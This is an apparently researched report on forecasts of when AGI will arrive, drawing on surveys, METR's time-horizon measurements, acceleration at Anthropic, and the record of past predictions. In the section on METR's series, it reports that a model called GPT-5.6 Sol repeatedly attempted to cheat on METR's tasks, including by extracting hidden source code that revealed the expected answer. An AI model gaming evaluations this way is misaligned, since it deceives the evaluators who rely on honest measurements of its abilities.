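- There is a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

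Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group's biggest reason for moving its dates earlier was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. thezvi agrees that the dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main reason for the earlier dates is that AI might speed up its own development. His reasons for the later ones include a shortage of computing power and the possibility that notes cannot make up for a lack of continual learning. He gives only a 50% chance that such an AI will be doing at least half of knowledge-work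 jobs within ten years of its arrival.

Sceptics' dates are harder to find, because many sceptics dispute the method or the definition. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route, and Marcus thinks Astra isn't AGI, but neither claim includes a year. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, however, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI would take another decade. Two months later Karpathy wrote that new programming agents were transforming his profession, but he was not giving a new date for AGI.

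Karpathy's ten-year forecast points to about 2035. That was sceptical by the standards of people who build AI, but it is 15 years earlier than the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and only a year later than Alexander's forecast.

### Who answers, and why

The AI Impacts surveys may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who think AI has great potential are more likely to become AI researchers, which could make the dates too early. But the leading companies publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its names, so their staff are probably under-represented. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that those at universities were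 more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Adding more company staff to the survey would therefore probably make its dates earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

Most people invited to take the AI Impacts survey do not answer. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. The results would be skewed if people with that concern were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2023 and found no large effect. They paid participants, limited what the invitation revealed about the subject, and found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought a lot about when AI would surpass people. That low figure is good evidence against the suspicion that enthusiasts filled in the survey,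 but it also means that most respondents had not thought very hard about its main question.

Company leaders think about AGI constantly and see models before the public does, but few people who thought AGI was centuries away would found a company to build it. Leaders also have reasons to sound confident. *The Economist*, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), wrote that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He may sincerely expect it by 2029, but his wording is weaker evidence of that because he chose some of it to persuade people.

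Sceptics have a stake in the outcome too. LeCun has founded a company to develop world models, and the company would be worth more if language models failed. An academic who has spent twenty years on a different approach may be glad to hear that scaling is not enough. In both camps, a forecast deserves more trust when it goes against the forecaster's interest, as when Kokotajlo's group moved to later dates even though the earlier ones had made its scenario famous.

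### How quickly the answers go out of date

AI Impacts published its latest survey answers about 21 months after collecting them. The respondents had not seen GPT-5, and the best systems at the time could not have played an ARC-AGI-3 game well. The AAAI's respondents answered at about the same stage of AI development. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026 predates GPT-6 Astra. The median expert in that survey predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

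The sceptics might give earlier dates if someone asked them again, since forecasts have usually moved in that direction. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of forecasters and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years. It also judged none of them especially reliable.

But a recent forecast can be an overreaction to the latest news, and a date that moves by several years within a year is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many people had pushed their dates back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. In November, after a single report from METR, some of the same community brought their dates sharply forward. thezvi thinks that many of them were responding to evidence they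 should have noticed months earlier, and that others had gone too far.

### Disagreement about the event and about the pace

Two people who give different dates may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may agree about that but define general intelligence differently. The table compares pairs of forecasts to distinguish these possibilities.

| Forecasts | Is the event the same? | Do they disagree about the pace? |
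|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations | Nearly, by the definitions, though respondents may not have read them that way | Probably not much, since the same kind of people gave both answers |
| Metaculus: 2028 for "weakly general" AI, 2032 for "general" AI | No. The later date requires a much harder Turing test and a robot | They need not |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Yes | By about three years |
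| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2050) and Alexander (2034) | No. The panel requires better than 90th-percentile work in every desk occupation, a limit on cost and a majority vote | Probably, but the stricter event could account for some of the 16 years |
| Hassabis (2028 or 2029) and Karpathy (about 2035) | Unclear, because neither date comes with a test | By about six years, if they mean the same thing |
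| The AI Futures Project and thezvi on a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Yes | Slightly. The group puts the chance above 50% and thezvi below it |
| Cybernews's respondents: "already exists" (22%) and "never" (4%) | The wording is the same, but "a wide range" of tasks allows different readings | Not necessarily. They may disagree about whether today's systems qualify |
| Alexander: AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (2034), and AI doing half of them (perhaps ten years later) | No. One is ability and the other is use | No. One person holds both views |

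## Trend extrapolation and the record of past forecasts

Many forecasts of AGI within a few years rely on extending a single chart. METR, a non-profit, plots the length of the tasks that each new model can complete. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and forecasters extend that line to tasks that take people months or years. People have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, so readers can also check such dates against the record of past forecasts.

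### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its results, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe the procedure:

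1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours.
2. It runs the model several times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve that gives the model's chance of success, P, on a task of length t: P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k). A larger k means that success falls away faster as tasks get longer.
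4. The horizon is h, the length at which P is 50%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Only one curve of this kind passes through both points, with k at about 0.585. It gives these chances of success:

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
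|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

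### The series and its limits

The first five rows below come from METR's (2026) January update, which recalculated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. Those values are slightly out of date because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Astra figure is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

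| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
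| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many failures on longer tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

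Cheating by models is a newer problem. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures may hide an ability the model has, but counting them as successes credits it for solving a different problem.

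On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, horizons were still doubling, about every 3.6 months. The new tasks should make values above 16 hours less arbitrary, though a task that would take a person several weeks is expensive to time.

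The measured pace depends on which tasks METR uses. In its January update, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, an early GPT-4's fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

### From half a day to a month

A working year of 2,000 hours averages about 167 hours a month. A 12-hour time horizon would have to double about 3.8 times to reach that length (167/12 ≈ 13.9 ≈ 2^3.8). METR's January update gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts.

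| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Wait for a 167-hour horizon | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 25 months | March 2028 |

The forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the pace. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval before rounding, a month-long horizon would take 21 months to reach at the middle pace. If the true horizon was 66 hours, the wait would be 6 months. The November figures, a horizon of one 40-hour week in September and a doubling time of 3.6 months, lead to a month-long horizon in about April 2027, which is within the same range.

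### What the step to general intelligence assumes

A model with a 167-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at month-long software tasks that come with complete instructions. Extrapolating from that to a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks requires several more assumptions, starting with how often the machine has to succeed.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the 50% success threshold is low and that reliability is the main weakness of language models. METR replies that its 50% and 80% trends rise at similar rates, and it expects trends at stricter thresholds to do the same. If so, a higher threshold only postpones the forecast date. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon, a delay of about 15 months at 131 days per doubling. On the curve above, its 95% horizon was 7.3 doublings below its 50% horizon, a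 delay of about two and a half years. METR does not have enough very short tasks to check that part of the curve.

Another assumption is that software can stand in for other work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends, but the length of the horizon differed between fields, and METR expects horizons for all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a thousandth as long as software's and doubles at the same pace, every 131 days, the field trails software by about ten doublings, or about three and a half years.

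Earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to using human time to measure difficulty. One task in the collection, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts nearly 24 hours. Circling the r's in "strawberry" takes a person a few seconds, but a model could still plausibly fail at it in 2025. It is therefore risky to infer from a model's long time horizon that it can do every task that takes people less time. The objection does less to undermine the trend within software, because longer software tasks have in practice been harder for models too.

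### Messy work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, partly because the tasks are so artificial. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: software scores the results, the model doesn't interact with anyone else, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its own staff. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.

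Some tasks in the November update required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to write code by running the code and rewarding what works, but they may need a year to find out whether a research direction was good.

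The horizon is much lower in records of real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks. The bottom two rows of the table below are rough estimates from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two success rates, with the task-length ranges treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
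| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At the 50% success threshold, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart but from a far lower level. At the 80% threshold, it barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because the calculation extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result from OpenAI's more detailed data. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively.

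Some of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to the project, and it expects someone who knows the code to be much quicker, so a task METR rates at four hours might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Neither point explains why OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models.

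### Computing power and feedback

Companies have used far more computing power for each generation of models, and the growth in time horizons may depend on that increase. Suppose horizons double whenever companies triple their computing power. If companies quadruple it every year, horizons double every 9.5 months. If shortages of chips, electricity or money limit them to doubling it every year, horizons double every 19 months. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential.

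On the other hand, AI might speed up the research that produces it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main estimate, that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

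The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the gain to rising spending and other inputs. Outsiders cannot resolve these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

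Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were even roughly right, their individual gains were much larger than the company's twofold gain, perhaps because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones are worth running. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too.

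### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project has called METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. One of the methods behind its *AI 2027* scenario went roughly like this:

1. Start with the current 80% horizon on METR's scale.
2. Choose the horizon that an AI would need in order to do all the programming at a leading AI company. Nobody can measure this, so the forecasters supplied their own estimates.
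3. Extend the trend, allowing a substantial chance that each doubling will take 10% less time than the one before.
4. Shorten the remaining wait as AI takes over more of the research, then repeat the calculation many times with different assumptions to get a spread of dates.

Under the third step, if the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes only 1,310 days. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in about three and a half years, whether it starts at 12 hours or 12 seconds. A critic who writes as titotal criticized this in 2025, arguing that such a curve largely fixes the answer in advance.

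The group chose this curve because a person who can do a two-year project can usually do a four-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills than the early ones. But METR found that a plain exponential fitted the results for models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like the group's curve, reaches infinity at a fixed date. The evidence for acceleration came later, and most of it is from Anthropic.

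The group moved its dates earlier again in November 2026 because of that evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This result depends mostly on the assumption of compounding, and one doubling of speed does not show that the next will follow.

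Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's original study provided little information about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading when the measured doubling time was seven months. The later, faster trend weakens the case against those forecasts, but not the argument that the study provided little information about AGI.

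### Simon and Minsky

AI researchers have made overconfident forecasts since the field began. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, speaking for himself and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

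Simon's broader forecast did worse. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said he had been misquoted.

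Both men had good reason to be impressed by programs that could prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems. Most people find these tasks hard, so it was natural to assume that programs would go on to do easier ones. They did not, because tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Anyone who concludes that an AI able to complete month-long software tasks could do all human work risks the same mistake, because programming, like logic and algebra, is hard for most people and can be checked by a computer.

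### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Such dates are near enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone checks them.

People still repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but it rested on a misread spreadsheet column. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their finding that the predicted dates cluster doesn't depend on that column.

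The AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024, with waits of 24 and 18 years, fall within the same range of 15 to 25 years. However, the expected date has moved earlier, whereas it would recede by about a year every year if researchers were only repeating a comfortable number. Company leaders who predict a wait of two or three years are outside this range, and the public will be able to check their forecasts soon.

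### Early and late arrivals

Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to mark than forecasts of AGI, and they have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016: AI writes high-school essays by 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so by about 2023 | Expected too late, by about three years |
| The same survey: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in the early 2020s | None had done so by then | Expected too early |
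| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022: gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 | Expected too late, by five and ten years |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | About a working week by November | Expected too late |

Cotra assumed a somewhat faster pace than the long-run trend and gave a one in five chance to a horizon of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR changed its tasks before the November result, so the comparison isn't exact, but the outcome seems to be near the top of the range she thought likely.

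Insiders also underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI can do all of a leading company's programming in March 2027, 23 months after publication. A self-assessment in February 2026 estimated that the scenario's measurable quantities had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be roughly on track. At 65% of the pace, those 23 months would become about 35, moving the date to March 2028.

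By August 2025, commenters in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, had noticed the shortfall. They pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by the end of that month, when the best model had about 75%. One commenter took the scenario's accelerating curve to imply an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 and doubted that any model would come close. He was right, since Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes that November.

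The scenario's four-hour forecast for December was about nine times the measured 27 minutes, but it was only some months early. By the following May, METR had reported an 80% horizon of just over three hours for Mythos Preview. thezvi now puts the speed-up of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. The forecast was therefore too fast on benchmarks in 2025 and, if METR's estimate holds, too slow on the research speed-up, the feedback it treated as most important.

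### What the errors justify

People tend to cite the Olympiad if they expect AGI soon and Simon if they don't, but neither example justifies moving every forecast in one direction. Forecasters have tended to expect AI to succeed later than it did at tasks with a clear test of success, such as exams and competition mathematics, and too early at physical work and general intelligence as a whole. This pattern rests on a handful of cases that people remember because they were striking, so it deserves only moderate weight.

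The recent record of forecasts suggests allowing for an earlier date than the trend implies when the forecast is for a score on a well-defined test. When the forecast is for a machine that can do any work a person can, the record suggests allowing for a much later date, without ruling out the early one.

How far a trend is extrapolated also matters. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours, made eleven months ahead, was less than one doubling below a 40-hour week, which is a respectable result. Going from a working week to a working year takes 5.6 more doublings. That would take about 20 months at the pace reported in November, or three years at the long-run average, and both estimates are for tasks with complete instructions and a 50% chance of success. No trend line yet covers the other abilities that human-like general intelligence would require, such as learning a job over a year or knowing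 which project is worth starting.
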